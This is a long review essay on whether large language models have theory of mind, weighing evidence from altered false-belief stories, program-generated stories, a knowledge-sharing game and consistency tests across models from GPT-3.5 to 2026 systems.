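Models look better when the change doesn't affect the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (2026), Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues tested five models and 30 university students on the Strange Stories. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully says that the tanks are in the mountains. To explain why, the reader has to see that he expects his captors not to believe him.

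In one version of the stories, the researchers removed helpful statements, such as that the prisoner will certainly lie, and in another they added distractions, such as that he had suffered a serious concussion. Each answer received between 0 and 2 points.

GPT-4o (2024) did about as well as the students overall, and neither change lowered its score by a statistically significant amount. The students did significantly worse with the distractions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3) did worse than the students overall, and both changes lowered their scores. Without the helpful statements, the three smaller models' scores fell significantly more than the students' scores did, which suggests that these models had been relying on those statements.

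Babarczy and colleagues take GPT-4o's results as preliminary support for the view that it has abilities resembling theory of mind. The results show that it didn't need the hints. But the prisoner has the same reason for his answer in every version, so a model that had memorised the explanation, or learned a template for double bluffs, would also have done well. The sample was also small, with the students split into three groups and five runs of each model counted as five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in performance.

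The study also included six new stories about invented animals, so nobody could have answered from memory. In one, the reader has to explain how scavengers that climb badly can feed on nimble mountain animals without hunting them. The answer is that the mountain animals get drowsy from lack of oxygen and presumably fall. GPT-4o averaged 1.43 points on these stories and the students 1.52. GPT-4o's score here is better evidence of general inference than its scores on the older stories, but the inferences are about physical events and animal behaviour, not beliefs.

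GPT-5's results on another moved-object test have the same limitation. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. The psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom designed this test in 2007 to detect whether people's own knowledge of where an object is distorts their estimates. GPT-5 put about 100% on the container where the character should expect the object and 0% on the one that really held it, regardless of how much reasoning effort it used. GPT-4o was much less consistent. GPT-5 showed no sign of the distortion, but a template that always picks the original container would produce the same numbers.

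### Which explanation fits the results?

The three explanations predict different patterns of success and failure on moved-object stories. This comparison uses the simplest template, which has no conditions about who saw or heard what.

| | New names and objects | Somebody tells the character about the move | The moved object is in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers predict | Mostly failure | Failure | Failure |
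| A simple template predicts | Success | Failure | Failure |
| General inference predicts | Success | Success | Success |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | Mostly success | Failure | Failure |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Success | Mostly success | Failure |
| Reasoning models (2025) | Success | Success | Almost always failure |

None of these models can have relied mainly on stored answers, because they did well on new stories. GPT-3.5 closely fits the simple template, since it gave the familiar answer with high confidence whether or not the change to the story had made that answer wrong.

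The later models don't fit any of the three predictions. They might have a more elaborate template, with conditions for whether the character was present or heard about the move but none for what the character can see on returning. Or they might have a fairly general procedure for working out beliefs from what people know, but often fail to infer that an object is visible. Either would produce the results in the table. Adding the sentence "Adu can see the flower" wouldn't show which is true, because either kind of model might then answer correctly.

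A better test would vary how the character finds out that the cat has moved. John might hear the cat miaow inside the box, notice that the basket feels too light, or find a trail of fur across the floor. A general procedure should handle most of these without a separate condition for each. When Ullman gave GPT-3.5 one such case, with the cat's tail sticking out of the box, the model still chose the basket.

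*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can still fail after simple changes to the format. The experiments with altered stories described here did not include any models from the second half of 2026, and the newest models may no longer fail when the flower is in plain view. GPT-3.5 failed the story about the phone call in early 2023, but all four reasoning models solved a new version of it three years later.

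## Does failing a changed story show that the ability is missing?

GPT-3.5 knew where John would look for his cat until Ullman added a phone call telling John about the move. Many researchers infer from failures like this that a model never had the ability its successes suggested. Grzankowski and colleagues call this inference the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

1. A system that has an ability should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
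2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare this to a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers'. The tutor would reasonably wonder whether the student had cheated or memorised reused questions.

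Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failing a changed story should sometimes lower our confidence that a model has the ability. How much it should do so depends on whether the task requires only that ability, and on how often someone with the ability would still fail.

### Competence and performance

Competence is an ability a system has, and performance is what it shows on a given occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics in an exam can perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that language model researchers use the distinction almost exclusively to explain away successes, and rarely to explain failures.

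Language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters inside them. Grzankowski and colleagues think the error is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

A model can also fail because it stops computing too soon. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn, an experimental model from 2025 that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions it ranked "jars" higher, but after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher. In other cases a second mechanism interferes, as memorised answers did in the small network that learned to add on a clock face.

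Psychologists who test children have long worried about task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. Turning sums into word problems, for example, makes an arithmetic test depend on reading too, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing open models, including Llama 2 (2023). For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was better, and the less demanding one was to check which sentence it gave a higher probability. The more demanding methods produced lower scores, especially for models with fewer parameters or less training. Hu and Frank didn't test reasoning about beliefs.

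*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This distinction wouldn't explain away GPT-3.5's failures on the altered stories, because Ullman measured the probabilities directly.

Some failures on belief questions disappear with help. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a test of what one character thinks another believes. Qwen2.5-7B (2024) got 9% right before training on example instructions and 94% afterwards (guessing would give 50%). But the earlier version could reach the maximum score when researchers gave it an explicit scaffold. Its 9% score therefore didn't show that it lacked the ability entirely, although the scaffold may have supplied part of it.

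GPT-4 (2023) could make the inference that another test required, but failed because it answered too cautiously. In one of the stories in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 typically replied that this wasn't clear from the story, which counted as wrong. The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right. A model that always chose "didn't know" would have done equally well, so they also wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction.

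### Does tracking beliefs include knowing what people notice?

An altered story may require more than the ability to track beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, using 14 stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers made small changes to the wording and ran each version of each story 20 times.

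| Version | GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
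| She looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" didn't help, which suggests that the models weren't failing because they misunderstood it. GPT-4 did well only when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. Given the results of the last two versions, this improvement is unlikely to come entirely from adding a sentence or mentioning something in Anna's mind.

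Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the version it solved was no closer to the classic story than the ones it failed. But the added sentence nearly gives away the answer. They also concede that inferring recognition from looking is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, so a model that needs to be told about the recognition lacks a robust version of the ability.

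Whether GPT-4's failure shows that the ability is missing depends on how narrowly we define the ability, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. GPT-4 had a good deal of the ability to work out what people believe from a list of what they have noticed. But if the ability also includes working out what they will notice, the test was fair and GPT-4 failed it. This broader ability seems more relevant to predicting real people, since nobody supplies such a list in everyday life.

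### People make similar mistakes

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah who took them. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and early or small language models often made the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues also mention experiments in which people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" and later remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Neither error shows that people can only associate familiar words.

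Models seem to fall for some of these traps more easily than people do. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the father's injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may not fall for this version as easily, but they think that in both people and models a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

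People can usually correct such a slip when someone points it out. Claude (2025) similarly corrected itself in one of the tests by de Haan and colleagues. In the story, Jake put toys in a shoe box and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. They infer that Claude could solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution. However, Claude began its correction by saying they were right to question its answer, so it may have taken the question as a hint that it was wrong.

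*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gave 757 people one altered false-belief story each, and they failed on half of the alterations. People in the same study had almost no trouble with ordinary false-belief stories. Pi and colleagues note that the transparent container was one of the alterations people found hard. The changes are evidently less trivial than Ullman assumed, although Hu and colleagues point out that the models still did significantly worse than the people.

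*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated picture of human competence. Unequal test conditions can also make models look less capable than they are. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

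### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Ullman argues that an informative failure should count for more than a high average score, because the successes usually have another explanation. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a general procedure or a story template. The procedure gets 99% of ordinary stories right and the template gets 98%. A hundred correct answers in a row then favour the procedure by only

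(0.99 ÷ 0.98)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8 to 1

This raises the probability of a general procedure from 50% to 73%. Now suppose the model fails an altered story that the procedure would fail 5% of the time and the template 95% of the time. That failure is 19 times as likely under the template, so the probability of a general procedure drops to 13%.

But if a model with a general procedure would also fail the altered story half the time, as people might, a failure lowers the probability only from 73% to 59%. Ullman's argument therefore depends heavily on how hard the altered story is for someone who has the ability.

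He would also start by putting the probability that a language model has a theory of mind below 50%. People readily see minds where there are none, much as they see faces in clouds, so he thinks researchers should begin with a strong presumption that the model lacks one.

Critics can also fairly object that a defender can always blame a failure on another demand of the task. Language models had done well on puzzles that show one string of letters changing and ask the solver to change another in the same way. Their scores fell when other researchers rearranged the alphabet. The original researchers replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did poorly without a programming tool. Such a reply is convincing only if somebody tests it, for example by giving the model the tool and checking whether its scores recover.

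A later success also doesn't necessarily show that the model had the ability when it failed, or that it has acquired it since. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which a company updates a model on the items it failed. A multiplication table that gained a new row after every wrong answer would score better and better without ever being able to multiply. Ullman similarly worried about publishing a program that generates altered stories, because a model could train on its output. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that are no longer being updated, preferably open ones.

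### Matching people's answers or their method

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, think much of the disagreement is about what it means to have theory of mind. It could mean attributing the same beliefs and desires as people do when they see somebody act, or using the same computation as people to attribute them. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether children and animals recognise themselves, but it wouldn't recognise itself.

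On their account, most of the favourable studies compare answers, while most of the unfavourable ones use altered stories to probe the computation behind the answers, so both can be right. But it is hard to say what computation humans use. People might apply a theory of how mental states cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from what they see to a judgement about someone's mind.

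The choice of standard also matters because people make errors. If people fail half of the altered stories, a model that passes them all matches people less closely than one that makes the same mistakes. Millière and Rathkopf want to know whether the model's method is general, even if people use a different one. Their standard seems better for deciding whether a model can work out beliefs in unfamiliar cases, because it doesn't reward copying human errors.

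Altered stories can be poor tests by any of these standards. They tend to be longer than the originals, with more characters to follow or some physics to work out. Their wording can also mislead. In one story used by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues think "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect that someone will be confused. Children who watch the scene acted out with dolls get no such hint, because there is no narrator.

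### When a failure is informative

A failure is more informative if people pass the same item under similar conditions and the model answers the control questions correctly, which shows that it followed the story.

A failure is also more informative if the error follows the familiar template. A confused model should do about as well as guessing, but GPT-4 got only 20% on the transparent containers, which suggests that the label led it to the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT (2023) solved the false-belief version of a story but failed the true-belief version, which should be easier for anyone who isn't following the template.

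Finally, if the failure shows that the ability is missing, the error should persist across wordings. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues used. Half of the passages ended with what the character "thinks" and half with where the character "goes" to get the object. Before its later training stages, OLMo 2 13B (2024) got only 19% of the true-belief passages right with "thinks", but 90% with "goes".

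OLMo's choices varied with what the character had seen. With "goes", it chose the new location in 90% of the passages where the character saw the move and 46% of those where the character didn't. With "thinks", these figures were 19% and 6%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that "thinks" pushes models towards answers that give the character a false belief, since writers usually choose "knows" when the belief is true. They argue that this habit could interfere with reasoning about beliefs, so it doesn't show that the reasoning is absent. Adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder, but the difference is much smaller.

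The failures of GPT-4 and the later reasoning models meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Failure | Do people pass? | Did the model follow the story? | Is it the familiar wrong answer? | Does it persist across wordings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), Lisa's remark about the curtains | Mostly | It recognised that the remark was hurtful | No, it declined to choose | No |
| GPT-4 (2023), transparent container | Often not | No control question | Yes | Yes, until the story states that Anna recognises the contents |
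| Reasoning models (2025), flower in plain view | Not tested | No control question, but Claude listed the events correctly | Yes | One wording per story |

The flower stories could become strong evidence that the reasoning models lack the ability if most people passed them and the models kept failing when researchers reworded them. If people also said Adu would go back to the chest, the models' failures would be much weaker evidence.

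## Do models solve social problems they cannot have seen?

De Haan and colleagues gave GPT-5 (2025) the Strange Stories, a 1994 test about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, and asked it to justify its answers. It got full marks, but psychologists have published and discussed those stories for three decades, so the result is weak evidence about how GPT-5 reached its answers. A better test uses unseen problems, written or generated so that neither they nor close variants were in the training data. A model can't solve these with stored answers, and a familiar template is less likely to fit them.

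### How much an unseen problem is worth

Suppose a model that uses general inference gets 95% of problems right, familiar or not, and a model that relies on memory gets 90% of the familiar ones right. A correct answer to a familiar problem is then only weak evidence of general inference, because the first model is about 1.06 times as likely as the second to give it (0.95 ÷ 0.90). Ten such answers in a row are about 1.7 times as likely from the first model.

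On unseen problems, the second model has no stored answers and has to fall back on a template. If the template gives the right answer 55% of the time, ten correct answers favour general inference by

(0.95 ÷ 0.55)¹⁰ ≈ 236 to 1

If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, solving ten familiar problems raises the probability of general inference from 50% to 63%, and solving ten unseen ones raises it to 99.6%.

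A few errors greatly weaken the evidence for general inference. Nine correct answers out of ten favour it by about 15 to 1, but eight out of ten favour neither explanation, because a model that is right 95% of the time would rarely miss two and a model that is right 55% of the time would rarely get as many as eight. Many scores on unseen problems are in this range. With a hundred problems, a score of 80% would fit neither explanation well and suggest something in between, such as an elaborate template or a general procedure that often goes wrong.

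The calculation also assumes that the ten problems are independent, so that a template that fits one is no more likely to fit the next. That assumption fails if all ten stories have the same plot with different names. A template that fits one will probably fit them all, so ten correct answers are little more evidence than one, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. The assumption can also fail when the plots differ. If the right answer is always the first place mentioned in the story, a model could pass every item by choosing that place. A single author may also reuse the same kind of misunderstanding. Running one story ten times mostly measures whether the model is consistent.

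Trott and colleagues gave 41 open-weight models 192 passages, which come from only 12 scenarios. In one, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each scenario has 16 versions, which vary what the character sees, how the last sentence is worded, and which place the passage mentions first and last. A model that always picks the most recently mentioned place would therefore get some versions wrong. But a perfect score would still be closer to 12 independent pieces of evidence than to 192. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics by letting the effect differ between scenarios.

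Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew. They gave relatively more probability to the new place when the character had seen the move, by more than chance would explain. A model could be sensitive in this sense and still give many wrong answers. The best model scored 74.5%, below the 82.7% scored by 613 human participants, who each completed one passage.

The models were small by current standards, with 14 million to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in size, but increasing size didn't close the gap within the range tested. The researchers also tested seven larger models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B (both 2024). All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, and the best scored 73.4%.

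The models only had to complete a sentence, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. This format doesn't seem to have held them back much. When the researchers instead asked the 21 instruction-tuned models a question, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve. Some models may also have trained on the passages, since Trott and other researchers wrote them for a study published in 2023 and many of the models came out later, but if so, it didn't help them much.

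### Stories written by a program

A computer program can write far more new stories than a person can and keep track of the right answers as it goes. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built such a program, ExploreToM, in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. Its characters can enter and leave rooms, move things, change them (by salting an apple, say), and tell each other what happened. A character may also watch in secret, or miss an event while looking at a phone. After every action, the program updates the state of the world, what each character believes, and what each character thinks the others believe. When a person answered 100 of its questions, 99 of the answers agreed with the program's.

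Stories generated at random make a poor test of theory of mind. When Sclar and colleagues generated some using only the simplest actions, the correct answer differed from the true state of the world for just 5% to 9% of the questions. A model that ignored the characters' beliefs and always reported the facts would have scored over 90%.

ExploreToM searches for difficult stories by adding a few actions at a time, asking the model questions about each unfinished story, and prioritising the stories on which the model does worst. The researchers did this for 18 combinations of actions. GPT-4o (2024) got 77% right on its best combination but only 9% on its worst, and Llama-3.1-70B (2024) got 0% on its worst. The 9% and 0% figures are the lowest results from a search for difficult stories, though they are often quoted as if they were the models' scores on a new test.

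Searching for failures lowers a score even if a model has no particular weakness. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong at random, and each story comes with five questions. If somebody tries 50 stories and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score has about a 99% chance of being 60% or lower, although the model's real accuracy is 90%.

Testing a model on stories that the search selected against a different model can help separate slips from real weaknesses, because random slips wouldn't carry over. In a random sample of questions, GPT-4o got 61% right on the stories selected against it, 68% on those selected against Llama and 74% on those selected against a third model, Mixtral. So the stories are hard for GPT-4o, but far less hard than you would conclude from the 9% figure. None of these figures estimates how GPT-4o would do on false-belief stories not selected for difficulty.

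The lowest scores also probably do not come mainly from errors about beliefs. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on the character asked about from questions whose answer is the same for every character. GPT-4o scored 58% on the first kind and 37% on the second. For the combination of actions where it scored 9%, the breakdown is 58% on the first kind and 9% on the second. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble keeping track of where things are, which they need to do before they can work out who knows where things are. Some reasoning models tend to assume that characters are mistaken, and a similar tendency might also contribute to the low scores.

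Models can also train on a public generator's output, as Ullman feared, so a new story from that generator may follow patterns that a model has already learned. Sclar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 of ExploreToM's questions and answers, and its score on ToMi, the older collection of Sally-Anne-style stories, rose from 68% to 95%. On BigToM, whose stories are less similar to ExploreToM's, its score rose from 75% to 81%. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, it stayed below 1%, perhaps because the training stories were much shorter.

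In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) generate stories without searching for failures. Their program, StorySim, takes a fixed outline of a few key events and fills in the rest at random. In a typical story, people walk between a hallway and several rooms. Bob and Alice meet, Bob sees Alice go to room 3, and Alice later goes to room 5 without Bob seeing her. The model must then say where Bob thinks Alice is.

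GPT-4 (2023) and DeepSeek R1 (2025) both got 100% on a version of the Sally-Anne story with five events. On StorySim's random stories of the same length, they got 75% and 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on longer StorySim stories, so people can do the task. The drop suggests that the models' perfect scores were partly due to familiarity with the Sally-Anne story, although following several people from room to room may also be harder than following one toy.

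Because the outline is fixed in advance, StorySim's scores estimate how well a model does on stories of that kind. But a hundred stories with one outline all test the same pattern. Getachew and Saparov partly addressed this by replacing the rooms with holes in a field and then with conference calls, and GPT-4's accuracy was similar in most cases.

They also wrote pairs of questions with the same answer, about stories with 100 events. In one pair, the first question is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" and the second is where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Every model they compared did worse on the belief questions than on the event questions. GPT-5.4 (2026) scored within 9 points of GPT-4 on the belief questions. The event questions specify the moment that settles the answer, and the belief questions may mostly test whether a model can work out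 which moment that is.

Some of the errors seem to come from shortcuts. Of the models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) did best on questions about one character's beliefs but worst on questions about what one character thinks another believes. On those harder questions, it often named the place where the characters first met instead of the place where one of them saw another go.

### A game of asking, telling and passing

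A model could learn how stories about false beliefs usually end without being able to use beliefs to decide what to do. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) therefore tested 28 models released since May 2024 with a game in which they had to act on what the players knew.

The model plays as A, on a team with B, against C and D. The players put objects into a bag, a box and a basket, move them around, and enter and leave the room. Nobody can see inside the containers, and players outside the room can't see what happens in it. At the end, one player is chosen to say what is in one of the containers, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player, or pass. There is a half-point penalty for asking or telling, and none for passing.

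Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B has to say what is in the bag, B will say an apple and score nothing. The model should give up half a point to tell B about the ball, which leaves the team half a point ahead. If B had stayed in the room, telling B would waste half a point.

The game has four tasks, which Ackerman balanced so that a model that always made the same choice would score 50%:

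- In the own-knowledge task, the model has to answer the final question itself. It should ask B if it left the room while others stayed behind, and pass if it was there throughout.
- In the teammate-knowledge task, B either stayed in the room or left and missed a change.
- In the true-or-false-belief task, B left in every scenario, but the contents of the container changed in only half of them.
- In the teammate-or-opponent task, the model should help B but not C or D.

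Each model played each of 26 kinds of scenario ten times, with different objects. Ackerman searched four public collections of training text, totalling about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve phrases from the game and found few or no copies of most. The models are therefore unlikely to have seen the game, though similar games could exist in training text that companies keep private.

Ackerman reports that recent models match people at modelling what others know, even when they have to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. His results for seven of the more capable models, tested in this way, are more mixed:

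| Model | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 50% | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 50% | 98% | 60% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 50% | 87% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 50% | 77% | 53% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 50% | 92% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 62% | 90% | 63% | 77% |
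| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 60% | 83% | 58% | 54% |

Models could get their high scores on the teammate-knowledge task by telling B the answer whenever B has left the room, without checking whether anything changed. That rule fails on the true-or-false-belief task, where B always leaves, and six of the seven models got between 53% and 63% there. In one scenario, C put an orange in the bag, and then B and C left. Nobody had touched the orange since B saw it, but Claude Opus 4.6 still gave up half a point to tell B about it. The six models probably relied on something close to the template in which an absent character is always mistaken. GPT-5.2 got 98% on both tasks, so that template can't explain its answers.

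GPT-5 passed the own-knowledge task with written reasoning, but no model did much better than chance without it. In a typical scenario, C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves the room, and the model is told that it will have to name what is in the box. The other players are still inside and may have moved the apple, so the model should ask B. Ten people did about as well on this task as on the others. They came from online groups for people who work on AI alignment, so Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the game is clear and playable.

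But passing isn't obviously a mistake. Asking B guarantees half a point if B tells the truth. Passing earns a full point if the apple is still in the box, so it is the better choice for a player who thinks that is more than 50% likely. A model could therefore pass even if it had taken into account the chance that the apple was moved.

Two of Ackerman's control experiments make this explanation unlikely. In one, with no points at stake, he asked six of the models whether the player knew for certain what was in a container. They were right 95% of the time about B but only 61.5% of the time about themselves. In the other, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. For the model itself, the list gave the container's contents when the model left the room and included a note that things can happen while a player is outside. Six of the seven models in the table then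 got 100% on the own-knowledge task. So they could follow the rules and would give up points for information once the list made clear what they didn't know.

Ackerman concludes that models have a specific difficulty with modelling themselves. But the scenarios also differ in that the story describes whatever B misses, while it has to leave out whatever the model misses, so the model has to infer that something may have happened. Readers of ordinary stories can usually assume that an object stays where it is until the author says otherwise. The models may therefore have trouble with unmentioned events in general, much as the reasoning models in earlier experiments failed to infer that a flower was in plain view. One could test this with scenarios in which B and the model both leave, and the model has to judge whether B's information is still accurate.

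When models could reason in writing before answering, the best became nearly perfect on all four tasks, and several matched people on the own-knowledge task. GPT-5 wrote that the players who had stayed in the room could have moved the apple, and it asked B. DeepSeek R1 was less reliable and came to different conclusions about very similar scenarios. Models that could reason were also much better at keeping quiet when they had nothing useful to say. They sometimes gave up half a point to lie to an opponent who would otherwise have answered correctly.

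### Extra events and extra belief changes

Ackerman also made the scenarios harder in two ways. One set had more events, such as a player putting a stapler in a basket that nobody would ask about, but no more changes in what the players knew or believed. Another set had more changes in belief, and he compared it with scenarios that had the same number of events but fewer such changes. For example, B might leave after seeing a ball go into the box. C then moves the ball to the bag, which makes B's belief false, and moves it back, which makes the belief true again.

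Without written reasoning, the extra events had small and inconsistent effects, while the extra belief changes lowered accuracy on the tasks about a teammate's knowledge and beliefs. We would expect this from a system that keeps a record of what each player believes. It has to revise the record whenever a belief becomes true or false, and each revision is another chance to make a mistake, but irrelevant events require no revision. A system that compared the whole story with familiar ones should have trouble with both kinds of addition, because an irrelevant detail, such as a stapler in a basket, also makes the story less familiar.

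The result counts against that kind of template matching, but a narrower template could still explain much of it. A model that noticed only that B had left and that somebody had moved the ball would ignore the stapler. But if C put the ball back, the model would still mistakenly tell B that it had moved. The types of error a model makes could help distinguish the two explanations. A model using this template would nearly always err by telling B something B already knew, whereas a model that sometimes lost track of B's belief should also fail to tell B things B needed to know. In the main experiment, the models that answered immediately were especially prone to telling when they should have passed, which fits the template better. Ackerman calls the evidence for tracking suggestive, which seems about right.

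Models that wrote out their reasoning also did worse when belief changes were added, but they did worse with extra events too, apparently because more text gave them more chances to make mistakes. Neither addition affected their performance on the own-knowledge task, which Ackerman takes as a hint that they solve it in some way other than by tracking what they know.

### Other games, and mathematics

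Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a very different game in which two players have to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. It has no containers, and nobody leaves a room. Suppose one player is a baker and the other is a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "time". If each knows the other's job, they should both choose "mixture", which suits both jobs. If only the baker knows both jobs, they should both choose "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows the other's job, the researchers count "time" as correct because it relates to neither job.

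Of 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) chose the expected words nearly every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew both jobs, most of the others chose them in just 20% to 30% of games, and they often failed because that player ignored what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was instructed to think about who the other player was and what they knew. That failure is harder to interpret, because a baker who sees "molecule" on the list might reasonably guess that the other player is a chemist. It would help to know how often people choose "time". The game also had only ten pairs of jobs, so the near-perfect scores come from few distinct problems.

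Games with many rounds are also hard to memorise, because the opponent reacts to the model's own moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 and 184 people play a version of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. For the models, the researchers replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z. Some opponents predicted the player's next move from earlier ones, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player predicting theirs. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent, and did better than the people. It can't have memorised these games, but it could have won by spotting patterns in the opponent's moves, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

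The clearest recent cases of models solving problems without a stored answer come from mathematics. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved previously open results, and computers checked some of the proofs. Nobody had published these proofs, so the systems could not have stored them. But success in mathematics doesn't show that the same systems reason equally well about people. A proof starts from written premises, and software can check each step, so a system can discard failed attempts and try again. Predicting what a colleague will do often depends on facts nobody has stated, such as what she noticed when she walked into the room, and no software can check a guess about what she believes.

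## Do a model's answers and actions agree with one another?

A researcher can check whether a model's answers about a person's beliefs are consistent, even though nobody can observe those beliefs directly. Suppose a model predicts that a bookkeeper will try the old door code because she hasn't heard that it changed. If it is told that she tried the old code, it should infer that she probably hadn't heard about the change. If it is asked to help her get in, it should send her the new code. A system with a single model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour would use it for all three tasks, so its answers and actions should agree. A system that stores a separate pattern for each type of question could get most of them right, but its answers might not agree with one another.

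### Why agreement is separate evidence

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* with an imaginary room. Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he will open one and take a piece of fruit.

Suppose Jason likes apples, dislikes oranges, and believes that the box contains only oranges and the basket only apples. He should walk to the basket. If we know only his tastes and that he walked to the basket, we can infer that he must have thought the box contained only oranges, because otherwise he could have taken an apple from it without walking. A model might predict the walk correctly but then say that Jason thought the box contained apples. These answers conflict, because given that belief,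 the model would predict that he opens the box.

The same check works with probabilities. Say a model gives a 90% chance that Jason chooses the basket if he thinks the box contains only oranges, and 10% if he thinks it contains only apples. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand and Jason chooses the basket, the probability that he expected oranges in the box should be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

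A model that answers 50% isn't using its own predictions.

Agreement is different from accuracy. A system that used the rule that people seek out fruit they dislike would be wrong about Jason, but its answers could agree perfectly with one another. Conversely, suppose a model gets 80% of two-option questions right in both directions. If one procedure produces both sets of answers, the errors should mostly fall on the same cases, so the answers should nearly always agree. If two unrelated patterns produce them, the answers will agree in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

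Agreement doesn't prove that a model uses a general procedure, though. In Block's thought experiment, the programmers kept the stored replies consistent by answering as Aunt Bertha would. And a system with a single model of Jason could still occasionally slip and contradict itself.

### Fruit and films

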